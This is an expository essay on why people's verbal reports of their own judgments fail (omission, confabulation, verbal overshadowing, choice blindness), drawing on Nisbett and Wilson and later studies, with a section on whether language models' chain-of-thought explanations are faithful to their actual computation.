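# Unreliable verbal reports of expertise, from verbal overshadowing to confabulated reasons

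## Three ways a report of one's own judgment can fail

A verbal report is what a person says about their own judgment, skill or reasoning: why they hired one applicant and not another, how they stay upright on a bicycle, what made them distrust a signature. Courts, employers and psychologists often ask for such reports, and psychologists have spent decades testing them, with mixed results. People often misstate what caused their own judgments, experts leave out much of what they do, and under some conditions describing a thing seems to make people worse at recognizing it. The same questions now apply to AI systems, which produce fluent accounts of their own reasoning, because fluency doesn't show whether an account is true.

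Suppose a family doctor sees a small boy with a cough. Nothing in the examination looks serious, but something about him bothers her, so she sends him to hospital, where he turns out to have pneumonia. A colleague asks her how she knew.

Doctors like this do seem to exist, though the evidence for them is thinner than the anecdotes suggest. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covered 3,890 children in Flanders. At the end of each visit, the doctor noted any feeling that something was wrong, "even if the clinician was unsure why". The ordinary clinical assessment pointed to nothing serious in 3,369 of the children, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had recorded a gut feeling for two of those six, and for 44 children who had no such infection. The feeling was therefore about 25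 times as common among the seriously infected children as among the rest, but that estimate rests on only two children (95% confidence interval 8 to 82), and a doctor who acted on the feeling would have been right about once in 23 times.

By contrast, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a larger English study of 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections, found no link between gut feeling and a later return visit after adjusting for other factors. But those factors included pallor, fast breathing and other signs that had contributed to the feeling. If a hunch is mostly a summary of such signs, adjusting for them would remove the link even if the hunch did predict return visits.

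Answering the colleague's question can go wrong in three ways. The doctor may be unable to say most of what she noticed (omission). She may name something that played no part in her decision (fabrication). Or describing what she noticed in detail may make her worse at spotting the next sick child (interference). Omission and fabrication can each occur more or less on their own, and interference can do harm that neither of them accounts for.

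### Omission, fabrication and interference

The philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that shows in performance but that its holder cannot fully state is usually called tacit knowledge. Polanyi's earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still cycle happily. It also gives an example from medicine, where a textbook's list of the symptoms of a disease is useless to a student who hasn't learned to apply it at the bedside.

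Knowledge can be tacit even if someone could state it. A motion study can identify which muscles a cyclist uses, but his knowledge is tacit because he could use them before anyone told him which they were. Tacit knowledge can also be conscious. Polanyi noted that a skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body and still can't give the principles by which he stays up.

For omission with nothing else wrong, there is a small example that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, took from George Miller. Ask someone for their mother's maiden name and the answer arrives at once. Ask how they came up with it and they will usually say that they don't know, it just came to them. They have named no false cause, and the name is no harder to recall afterwards. Nurses can be in much the same position. In *Understanding the processes involved in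 sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*, an interview study about spotting a life-threatening reaction to infection, one participant called it "hard to explain" and said that such patients "look different". That is honest, and not much use to a trainee. (It is also only an interview, so it is evidence that the nurse couldn't explain the judgment and not that the judgment was good.)

Fabrication is the opposite failure. After reviewing experiments in which people misidentified what had influenced them, Nisbett and Wilson reversed Polanyi's phrase, writing that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". People who fabricate in this sense are mostly sincere, although the word suggests lying.

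A group of family doctors in Plymouth shows what it looks like in practice. In 1995 Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, described how they had shown doctors 130 imaginary patients on a computer. Each patient came with 13 cues, such as cholesterol level, age, smoking and family history, and the doctors rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers then fitted a model to each doctor's ratings, of the form

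rating ≈ b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃x₁₃

where each x is the value of a cue and each b is a weight for how much that cue counted. Afterwards they asked the doctors which cues they had used. Of the 34 doctors interviewed, 31 said that a family history of heart disease had made them more likely to prescribe. The fitted weights showed a statistically significant effect of that kind for 7 of 33.

The errors were almost all fabrications rather than omissions, at least among the 13 cues on the screen. Doctors who said they had ignored a cue mostly had, but their claims to have used one were unreliable. The interview came after the last patient, so it can't have interfered with the judgments. However, a weight can fail to reach significance and still not be zero. Some of those doctors may have given family history a little weight, but too little for 130 cases to reveal, which would make the gap between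 31 and 7 too wide.

Interference is the strangest of these failures and the least well established. Describing something in words can make people worse at recognizing or doing it afterward, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. The best-known case is memory for faces. Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, cite a meta-analysis that found a small average effect, about 0.12 on roughly the scale of a correlation, where 1 would be a perfect link. Some laboratories have failed to find any effect.

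People sometimes seem to get worse at recognizing a face after describing it because they describe it badly and then remember the bad description. But Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, pointed to many studies in which the quality of the description had no relation to how well people did later. In one experiment, people saw two faces, described one of them, and got worse at recognizing both. Describing a face involves no claim about causes, so there is nothing to fabricate. Every description does leave something out, so nobody can produce interference without any omission. But people hadn't described the other face, so gaps and errors in a description of it can't explain why they got worse at recognizing it.

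Polanyi thought that attending to the elements of a skill impairs it while the attention lasts, but that taking a familiar appearance apart can deepen a person's grasp of it if they put it back together afterwards. Van den Bruel and colleagues were more optimistic. They recommended that doctors reflect on where their gut feelings come from to sharpen their skills, though their study didn't test this advice.

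### Products and processes

Nisbett and Wilson explain why an honest person might name a false cause by distinguishing the products of thought from its processes. A product is something that turns up in the mind, such as a conclusion, an image, a dislike or an intermediate step. The process is whatever led from one product to the next. People know many products that no outsider knows, such as what they are feeling, attending to or planning, and they can easily mistake this knowledge for a view of the process.

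Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He said he knew just what the process was: he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. That may well be true, and only he could have known it, but he mistook one step for the whole process. He still couldn't say how he had retrieved his uncle's name.

On their account, people fill the gap by judging what would be a likely cause. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may simply have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, and then used private knowledge only to check quickly that the people they most dislike weren't there.

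Nisbett and Wilson allowed that a guess like that will often be right. Confabulation is a sincere or fluent account of causes that is not based on access to those causes. It helps to distinguish it from fabrication because a confabulated account can happen to be true. The boldest version of their view, that people may have no direct access to any of their higher mental processes, needs much more evidence than the example of the uncle and the party.

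### Why a false report needs an outside record

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. They were writing about AI systems, but the terms are also useful for people's reports of their own judgment. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to its reader, whether or not it describes how the decision was actually made, and faithful if it correctly states what caused the judgment or output.

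The terms fit the doctor just as well. Say she tells her colleague that it was the boy's fever. This is an excellent answer medically, since about one child in 20 who comes to a family doctor with a temperature of 40°C or more has a serious infection. Yet temperature had no detectable influence on gut feeling in the Flemish data. The researchers had expected that it would. What did go with the feeling, very strongly, was a parent's worry that this illness was unlike earlier ones. So the fever story would be plausible and quite possibly unfaithful. (Only quite possibly: a high temperature may have worked by alarming the parents, and the researchers had told the doctors beforehand that a parent's unusual anxiety might give rise to such feelings, which could have nudged them.)

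The doctor's colleague couldn't learn any of this from what she said. If he pressed her for more detail, he would only get more of her own account. If he asked other doctors, they would say her reason made sense, because it does. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that people can't judge whether an AI system's explanation is faithful by looking at it, since if they already understood the system, they wouldn't need the explanation.

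An explanation can be useful even if it is false. A system could answer questions and highlight the words that supposedly mattered, choosing random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was a false account of how the system got its answer.

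Ordinary life doesn't correct people much either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames stress. If he sleeps soundly in the worst week of his life, he can keep the theory by deciding that the stress must have exhausted him.

Detecting a false report therefore requires evidence of the cause that doesn't come from the speaker. An experimenter can get it by randomly assigning doctors to read one of two versions of a boy's case notes, which differ only in that one has an extra line in which his mother says she has never seen him like this. If the doctors who read that line refer the boy more often, by more than chance would explain, the line caused the difference. If they all deny that it mattered, some of them are wrong, but the experiment can't identify which ones because it only measures a difference between groups.

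A model fitted to choices, like the one Evans and colleagues used, does give a record for each individual. But it needs many judgments from the same person, and it can only detect causes that someone thought to measure. It also can't easily separate causes that tend to occur together, such as fever and worried parents. Researchers who work with real patients can't choose how strongly the cues are correlated, but Evans and colleagues invented their patients and made the cue values so close to random that no two cues had a correlation above 0.20.

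The remaining kind of record comes from changing a part inside the system that made the judgment. This can be done with a neural network but not with the doctor.

### What changes when the speaker is a language model

A neural network is a computer program built from a great many simple units called neurons, which have little in common with brain cells beyond the name. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights the network learned in training, adds up the results and outputs a number.

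Activations are the numbers inside the network at one point while it processes an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in everything written so far, produces one more token (a word or a piece of one), adds this to the end, and starts over with the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the step as

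Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end.

Chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. It usually improves the answer, and it reads like someone thinking aloud.

Since a network's activations are all stored in computer memory, a researcher can test an explanation by intervention. The researcher overwrites the activations that supposedly caused an output, lets the network continue, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. But a researcher can have every activation and still not know which ones amount to a reason. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still have to assess faithfulness through proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

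A language model's skill at a task doesn't always match its ability to explain the task. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models optimize compilers (the programs that turn code into something a machine can run) and tune the settings of learning algorithms. When the real causes were mostly hidden from the models, they often chose actions that worked but gave the wrong reason why. When the causes were easy to observe, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both cases, but they were about compilers and algorithms, which a model can misunderstand for the same reason a person can. Whether a model can accurately explain its own reasoning is a separate question.

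Levy and colleagues, including Goldberg, compare chain of thought to a program that writes out the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is found by multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the products, so that 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs the earlier numbers it has written down to reach 42, but those numbers are results, and someone who saw only them couldn't be sure what arithmetic had produced them. The program could even write each number ten too high and subtract ten whenever it read one back, and it would work just as well. Like the uncle's name, chain of thought is on this view a real intermediate product that is easily mistaken for the process.

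The parallel with people is only partial. The doctor explains herself after she has sent the boy to hospital, so her explanation can't have affected what she did. A language model writes its chain of thought before it answers and reads it back at every step, so altering the text changes the input to the later computation. The text can therefore help cause the answer and still describe poorly how the model reached it. The quality of the description probably depends on the case. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation of a complicated system would ever be perfectly faithful, since any explanation short enough to be useful must leave something out. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

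## Stockings, word pairs and two strings: the 1977 case against introspection

The best-known evidence that people give false reasons for their own judgments comes from the article in which Nisbett and Wilson separated the products of thought from its processes. Several psychologists had already proposed that people can't observe their own thinking, but they were extrapolating from research on perception and memory and cited no data on judgment or choice. The idea is easy to accept for perception and memory. People can't say how their memory stores the names of animals, for example, and aren't expected to. But the same people will explain without hesitation why they took a job or disliked a film. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know how accurate those explanations are, and where they come from if people can't observe the process they are describing.

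They reviewed older experiments and added some small ones of their own. In most of these, they varied part of a situation, measured whether this changed people's answers, and then asked people whether it had.

### Causes that people missed

In the most famous experiment, 52 passersby in a shop took part in what they thought was a consumer survey, looking at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and saying which was the best quality. The researchers had set out to study something else and had tried, without success, to manipulate how the garments smelled, but they noticed that people favored whatever lay furthest to the right. People chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the full split as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right, which works out at 6, 9, 16 and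 21 people. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 70 tries.

No one mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When they asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. They hoped that this pair would bring to mind Tide, an American brand. All eight pairs they tried raised the share of students who gave the target answer, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

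When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that they had probably had an effect. To see whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated what they called an awareness ratio for each target word:

awareness ratio = (people who report an influence) ÷ (people the cue is estimated to have influenced)

Suppose 40 students memorize "ocean-moon" and 40 others don't, and 8 in the first group say Tide, compared with 4 in the second. About 4 in the first group would presumably have said Tide anyway, so the cue influenced an estimated 8 − 4 = 4 people. If one student reports an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influences is 1/4, or 25%. If six do, it is 6/4, or 150%, and about two of them must be wrong.

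The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words, no one reported an influence that had occurred, and for others, more than twice as many people reported one as the cue had probably affected. The measure is rough because the denominator is the difference between two fairly small numbers. A few students answering differently could change the ratio a lot, so some of the range is probably noise. Even a ratio of 100% wouldn't prove that people were aware of the cue's influence, since the four who reported it could be the four who would have said Tide anyway.

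The two strings come from an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but most missed a fourth, tying a weight to one cord and setting it swinging. Once they were stuck, Maier wandered across the room and casually put a cord in motion. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When asked how, they said it had just dawned on them. One, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the moving cord.

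Maier had also found a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he showed to some people before giving them the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't. Nisbett and Wilson took this to mean that even the third who had named the right hint may simply have picked the one that seemed most likely to have helped. The evidence is clever, but it comes from a single type of puzzle, a spatial one, which people may find unusually hard to talk about.

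Nisbett had seen something similar in an earlier study of electric shocks. Some people first took a dummy pill that they had heard would cause palpitations and trembling, and they tolerated four times as much current as the others. The theory was that they blamed the pill for symptoms that came from the shocks. Only 3 of 12 said that they had done this. A typical participant said that he used to build radios as a boy and had maybe got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the theory, people typically found it very interesting and said that many others probably thought that way, but that they hadn't.

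The participants may have been right about themselves. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson's argument conveniently protects the theory behind such experiments, because if people can't report their mental processes, their denials are no evidence against it. Nisbett and Wilson's partial answer was that something about the pill made the difference, whatever the process was, and people didn't mention the pill at all.

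In another of the new experiments, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half of them saw him act warmly, and half saw him act like a rigid autocrat who distrusted his students. His looks and accent were the same in both versions, and his mannerisms were nearly the same. Yet most of the students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who had seen the cold version said they disliked him partly because of his accent, looks and mannerisms.

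### Causes that people imagined

Nisbett and Wilson also looked for the reverse mistake. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read it as written, and others read it without the description of the baby's messy crib, the description of the baby's appearance, or both. Cutting these descriptions made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were; their average ratings differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the description had increased the passage's impact. Two thirds of those who had read about the baby's appearance said this had affected them, mostly by increasing the impact.

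The unchanged average doesn't prove that the description had no effect. It may have increased the scene's impact for some readers and reduced it for others, or the baby's drowning may have pushed ratings so high on the seven-point scale that the description could add little. Still, if 86% of readers had felt a real increase, an unchanged average would be a strange coincidence.

People were better at judging what had influenced them in a study of film ratings. Some viewers watched with the projector slightly out of focus, and others watched while a power saw ran in the hall. Neither lowered the ratings. Only 27% of the first group thought the poor focus had lowered at least one of their ratings, but 55% of the second group thought the noise had. Nisbett and Wilson called the focus result their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy.

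### Reports as judgments of plausibility

They explain all this the way they explained the partygoer, by saying that people name a likely cause. People judge what is likely using causal theories about what sorts of things produce what sorts of reactions. Some of these theories are explicit rules (I stopped because the light changed). Others are assumptions that most people in a culture share, or patterns a person has noticed, such as a golfer always being grouchy after a bad round. When they have no such theory, people can go by how well the cause seems to match the effect. People report the knit of a stocking because it sounds like a reason for preferring it, while its place on the table doesn't.

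Such theories are often true. Someone hit by a stranger will dislike the stranger and be able to say why. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when they noticed the real cause and would find it plausible, and no false cause seemed more plausible. They expected people to be wrong when the real cause seemed irrelevant or too small, such as the order in which they saw things, or when it was something that didn't happen. For example, a lack of friendly acts may lead someone to sense correctly that a person dislikes them, but they may then look for a hostile act to explain the impression.

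The account fits the Plymouth doctors too, since family history is a perfectly good reason to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug.

If this is right, an outsider should do about as well as the person concerned. An observer control tests this by comparing someone's report about themselves with the guess of an outsider who has the same public information. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. However the researchers put the question, their participants insisted that the other witnesses had made no difference. People who only heard the experiments described made the same mistake. Observers who heard about the word pairs also tended to credit the same pairs as the students had, and both groups' opinions correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects.

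In the most careful version, an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counselor in a crisis center. The researchers independently varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered questions such as how much knowing that a woman was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

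For each rating, the researchers averaged the readers' reports about each factor. They compared this average with the observers' average guess and with the factor's true effect, which is the average rating when the factor was present minus the average when it was absent. The correlations were as follows.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
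| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence, so the readers did very well on intelligence, and the observers did just as well (0.98). Both groups did very poorly on the other three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the two groups were using the same theories. They also proposed a stricter definition of awareness, under which people count as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than observers can.

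The definition is good because without it the argument would be unfalsifiable, as Smith and Miller complained it was. A wrong report would count as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, and a correct one would be attributed to a theory that happened to be right. With the observer control, people can prove Nisbett and Wilson wrong by giving more accurate reports than the observers do.

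The readers' failure to beat the observers is weaker evidence than it seems. The observers were almost perfect on intelligence, so even readers with excellent access to their own minds couldn't have done noticeably better. Two people can also reach the same answer in different ways. A man who says he ate because he was hungry may well know this directly, even though anyone could have guessed it. So the case against access has to rest on the other three ratings, where the readers had plenty of room to improve on the observers. But each of those correlations compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With five pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed this one and found clear evidence that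 the readers did have access.

### The authors' own caveats

Nisbett and Wilson openly acknowledged that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their experiments therefore can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, any more than a book of optical illusions can show how often people misjudge the length of a line.

They then added that their attempt at bias had mostly failed. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, many they expected to have no effect had one, and they were generally no better at predicting the effects than their subjects were at reporting them. If anything, this supports their theory. If everyone relied on the same ideas about what influences people, we would expect two professional psychologists with every incentive to get it right to do roughly as well as students who had just been through the experience.

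The results might have had other explanations. Someone who denied that position mattered might have been trying not to look silly, and someone who said a passage was moving might have been giving the answer the experimenter seemed to want. The factor the experimenters manipulated might also have been only a minor cause among several, in which case people could have been right to name something else as more important.

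They also conceded that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them in the middle of a thought, or trained them in what to attend to. They called such procedures "ecologically meaningless but theoretically interesting". Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, took this up with some relish, because his own method involves all of these things. His participants learn to describe whatever they are experiencing at the moment a beeper sounds. He argued that Nisbett and Wilson had shown only that people report badly on some mental processes, and had exempted his method from their conclusion. That seems fair as far as it goes. But Hurlburt asks people what they are experiencing and deliberately doesn't ask them why, so even if their descriptions are excellent, they don't bear on whether people know the causes of their choices. (Ericsson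 and Simon, the best-known defenders of verbal reports, also put most trust in what people say during a task or immediately after it.)

### What one shopper could know

Smith and Miller's deepest objection was that Nisbett and Wilson defined causality in a way that denies people access to it. In these experiments, a cause is a difference between groups. A student who reads the full Updike passage doesn't know how moved other students were by the shortened one, and can't find out by introspection. As with the boy's case notes, a difference between groups also doesn't show what caused any one person's choice.

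If position had no effect, each pair of stockings should have attracted about 13 of the 52 shoppers. The actual numbers were 6, 9, 16 and 21. Position could have produced this result by moving only about 11 people from the two pairs on the left to the two on the right, so the other 41 could have been right to deny that it affected their choice. It may have swayed far more people, but the figures don't show how many, or which shoppers' denials were false.

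Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, developed another objection that Smith and Miller had raised, which goes further because it accepts that position influenced everyone. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, preferring each new pair if it was no worse than the last. With identical stockings, this rule leads to the rightmost pair. A shopper who followed it and said that she chose on quality would be describing her rule correctly, and position would have mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. The interviewers didn't ask shoppers whether they were comparing each pair with the one before, which they would have needed to do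 to show that the shoppers were wrong about their own minds.

The rule can't fully explain the choices, since anyone who followed it strictly would have chosen the rightmost pair, and 31 of the 52 shoppers didn't. A looser version in which people sometimes imagine a difference between two pairs would fit better. But the objection doesn't depend on the details of the rule. If the last pair looked sheerer to a shopper and she chose it for that reason, then "it was sheerer" is a faithful explanation of her choice, even though the pair was no sheerer than the others.

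Part of Nisbett and Wilson's case still holds. A shopkeeper who knew about the position effect could sell more of one item by moving it along the table, and the customers would be unable to say that its position had influenced them. They would probably want to know this, but their ignorance of it doesn't mean they had no access to the process by which they chose.

A philosopher who replied to Newell and Shanks in the same journal issue agreed about the stockings but wondered why the shoppers hadn't reported the rule. The philosopher answered that the experiment is "a virtual invitation to confabulation", because the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair. Introspection therefore had nothing to find, and they fell back on theory. The philosopher compares judging introspection by this experiment to judging color vision by how well it works in the dark. Introspection could be very reliable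 when people do have reasons. The philosopher admits that this is hard to test, because it requires cases in which a person has a reason and the experimenter knows what it is. The objection is also weaker against the later experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they never made between options that really did differ.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from December 2025, goes further and argues that the stocking experiment never tested introspection. It finds two confusions in the usual reading. First, sceptics fault the shoppers for missing the psychological causes of their decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. Second, sceptics treat reasoning about a past choice, or remembering it, as if it were introspection. Even on this account, introspection cannot be trusted to answer an employer who asks why someone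 rejected an applicant, because the question is about causes and comes after the event.

Most of the replications measured which position people chose from, not what they said about their choice. Christenfeld found in 1995 that when Californian supermarkets stocked an identical product in three rows, shoppers took 52% of their items from the middle one. Nakajima and colleagues repeated this in Japan and found a preference for the right. With four rows, shoppers took 127, 143, 165 and 181 items from left to right, a much smaller increase than in the stocking experiment. Diners at a university cafeteria took almost twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left. Kruglanski and colleagues found the effect with athletic socks in 2005, but only when people were short of time. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006)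 reports a more direct replication, whose results Nakajima and colleagues describe as mixed.

The preference for the right may not have a single explanation either. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop, Nakajima put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant so that they would pick up goods with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. This makes it risky to assume that anyone, including the psychologists who said the shoppers didn't know their own reasons, knows why the 52 shoppers favored the right. It doesn't refute the comparison rule, though, because reaching for the nearest pair of scissors is a different task from judging the quality of stockings.

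### Whether people can beat the observers

The claim that observers do as well as the people concerned has held up less well than the stockings experiment. Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people did better than observers, and Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, also found an advantage for choices between options with several attributes. Newell and Shanks concluded that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that such evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but thought this conclusion understated the evidence.

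One study that Newell and Shanks discuss is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that people can draw only on shared theories. In 2000 Harries and colleagues went back to family doctors ten months after a task like the one in Plymouth. They showed each doctor 12 bar charts, one of how much weight that doctor had given to each cue and 11 of the weights colleagues had given. When asked to pick the three charts most like their own, the doctors included the right one 48% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance. They couldn't have recognized their own charts using only a theory that all doctors share.

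The same research suggests that the Plymouth study may have made doctors' insight look worse than it is. Real patients often have both excess weight and high blood pressure, so a doctor might treat the two as interchangeable. When judging imaginary patients in whom the two are unrelated, the doctor may rely sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. The fitted model will then give each only moderate importance, even though the doctor sincerely rates both as very important.

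None of this requires observing the process directly. A doctor may recognize her chart because she knows she has always worried more about smoking than her colleagues do. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for such private knowledge but suspected it was rare.

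## Reasons given for choices that were never made

The stocking experiment couldn't show which shoppers had given a false reason. In 2005 a group at Lund University in Sweden solved this problem by using a conjuring trick to get people to explain choices they hadn't made. The researchers could then know that an explanation was wrong without knowing how the person had really chosen.

### A card trick with faces

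Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them which face in each pair was more attractive. To swap the faces, the experimenter held up the two photographs with a card showing the opposite face hidden behind each. After the participant pointed at one, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, hiding the chosen photograph under his sleeve. About two seconds after last seeing the faces, the participant picked up the wrong one and explained why they had chosen it.

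Each person judged 15 pairs and gave reasons for six of their choices, and the experimenter swapped three of those six. Two people noticed a badly performed swap, and excluding them left 118 people and 354 swapped trials.

Participants showed any sign of noticing the swap as it happened on only 46 of these trials (13%). The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped faces from the pile. A generous count, which includes every swapped face they picked even if they also picked unswapped ones, raises the total to 26%. If the interview had ended after the question about whether anything had seemed odd, it would have added one detection.

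People who catch one swap start looking for others, so dropping every trial after a person's first detection lowers the two detection rates to about 8% and 20%. These figures come from *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013) by Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but they still missed most of them. The similarity of the two faces made no difference.

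Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a thing.

Some of the reasons were certainly false because they referred to a feature that only the wrong face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde said they chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the face the person had chosen, as when someone praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. These people had apparently remembered their reason without noticing that it didn't match the picture. Still other reasons, such as having a nice face, could have applied to anyone.

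### Why true and false reasons sound alike

Raters who didn't know whether a reason was for a real or a swapped choice found both kinds equally confident, detailed and emotional. The researchers had expected people to sound different when explaining a choice they hadn't made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then looked more closely at the wording of 391 new explanations, 228 for real choices and 163 for swapped ones. They used more than 30 measures, including counts of hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, pronouns and verb tenses.

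Explanations of real and swapped choices differed in two ways, but only among people whom the experimenter had encouraged to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones, and the figures for positive adjectives were 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations. About 50 comparisons should produce two or three differences of that size by chance. The measures were sensitive enough, though, to detect more than 20 differences between men and women.

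People may also make up the reasons for their real choices, but similar wording is weak evidence that they do. According to the 2006 paper, software trained to spot deliberate lies from their wording is right only about 60 to 65% of the time, and untrained people do little better than chance. If wording barely distinguishes lies from the truth, it probably won't distinguish sincere mistakes from the truth either.

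Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that people who are asked why they chose a face just describe the photograph in their hand. This would produce the same kind of words whether or not the photograph had been swapped. When it is the one they chose, their answer will often be right, because the features they describe may well be what attracted them. They would be confabulating in both cases, but the answer would be guaranteed to be false only after a swap.

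### Whether people notice and keep quiet

In a commentary on the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. They also suspected that some participants had noticed the mismatch but were reluctant to mention it. They said a swap involving moral decisions would be more convincing.

Johansson and colleagues replied that many participants were astonished to learn about the trick, which suggests they had not just been too polite to mention it. They had also tried the trick on supermarket shoppers, who tasted two jams or two teas, chose one, and then tasted their supposed choice again while explaining what they liked about it. The shoppers caught no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when one jam was cinnamon apple and the other was bitter grapefruit.

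*Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) describes a 2012 study of choice blindness about moral views. Shortly before an election, people in Sweden rated their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. The experimenters then reversed the meaning of two statements, left the ratings unchanged, and asked people to explain their ratings. Without prompting, people noticed about a third of the reversals when the statements were general principles, and nearly half when they concerned current issues. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and even where people had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed 31% of the reversals.

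That deals fairly well with the complaint about trivial choices, but less well with the social side of the experiment. Many of those who noticed something strange in the moral survey decided that they must have misread the statement the first time. *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) describes a study in which people noticed far more swaps if the experimenter seemed incompetent or was struggling with a fake equipment fault. So part of what looks like ignorance of one's own choice may be a sensible assumption that photographs on a table don't change.

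Evidence is mixed on whether people with more practice at defending a judgment are harder to fool. In the 2012 study, politically active people seemed better at catching reversals on current issues, but being politically active made no difference in a later experiment on political attitudes.

### What people can still recover

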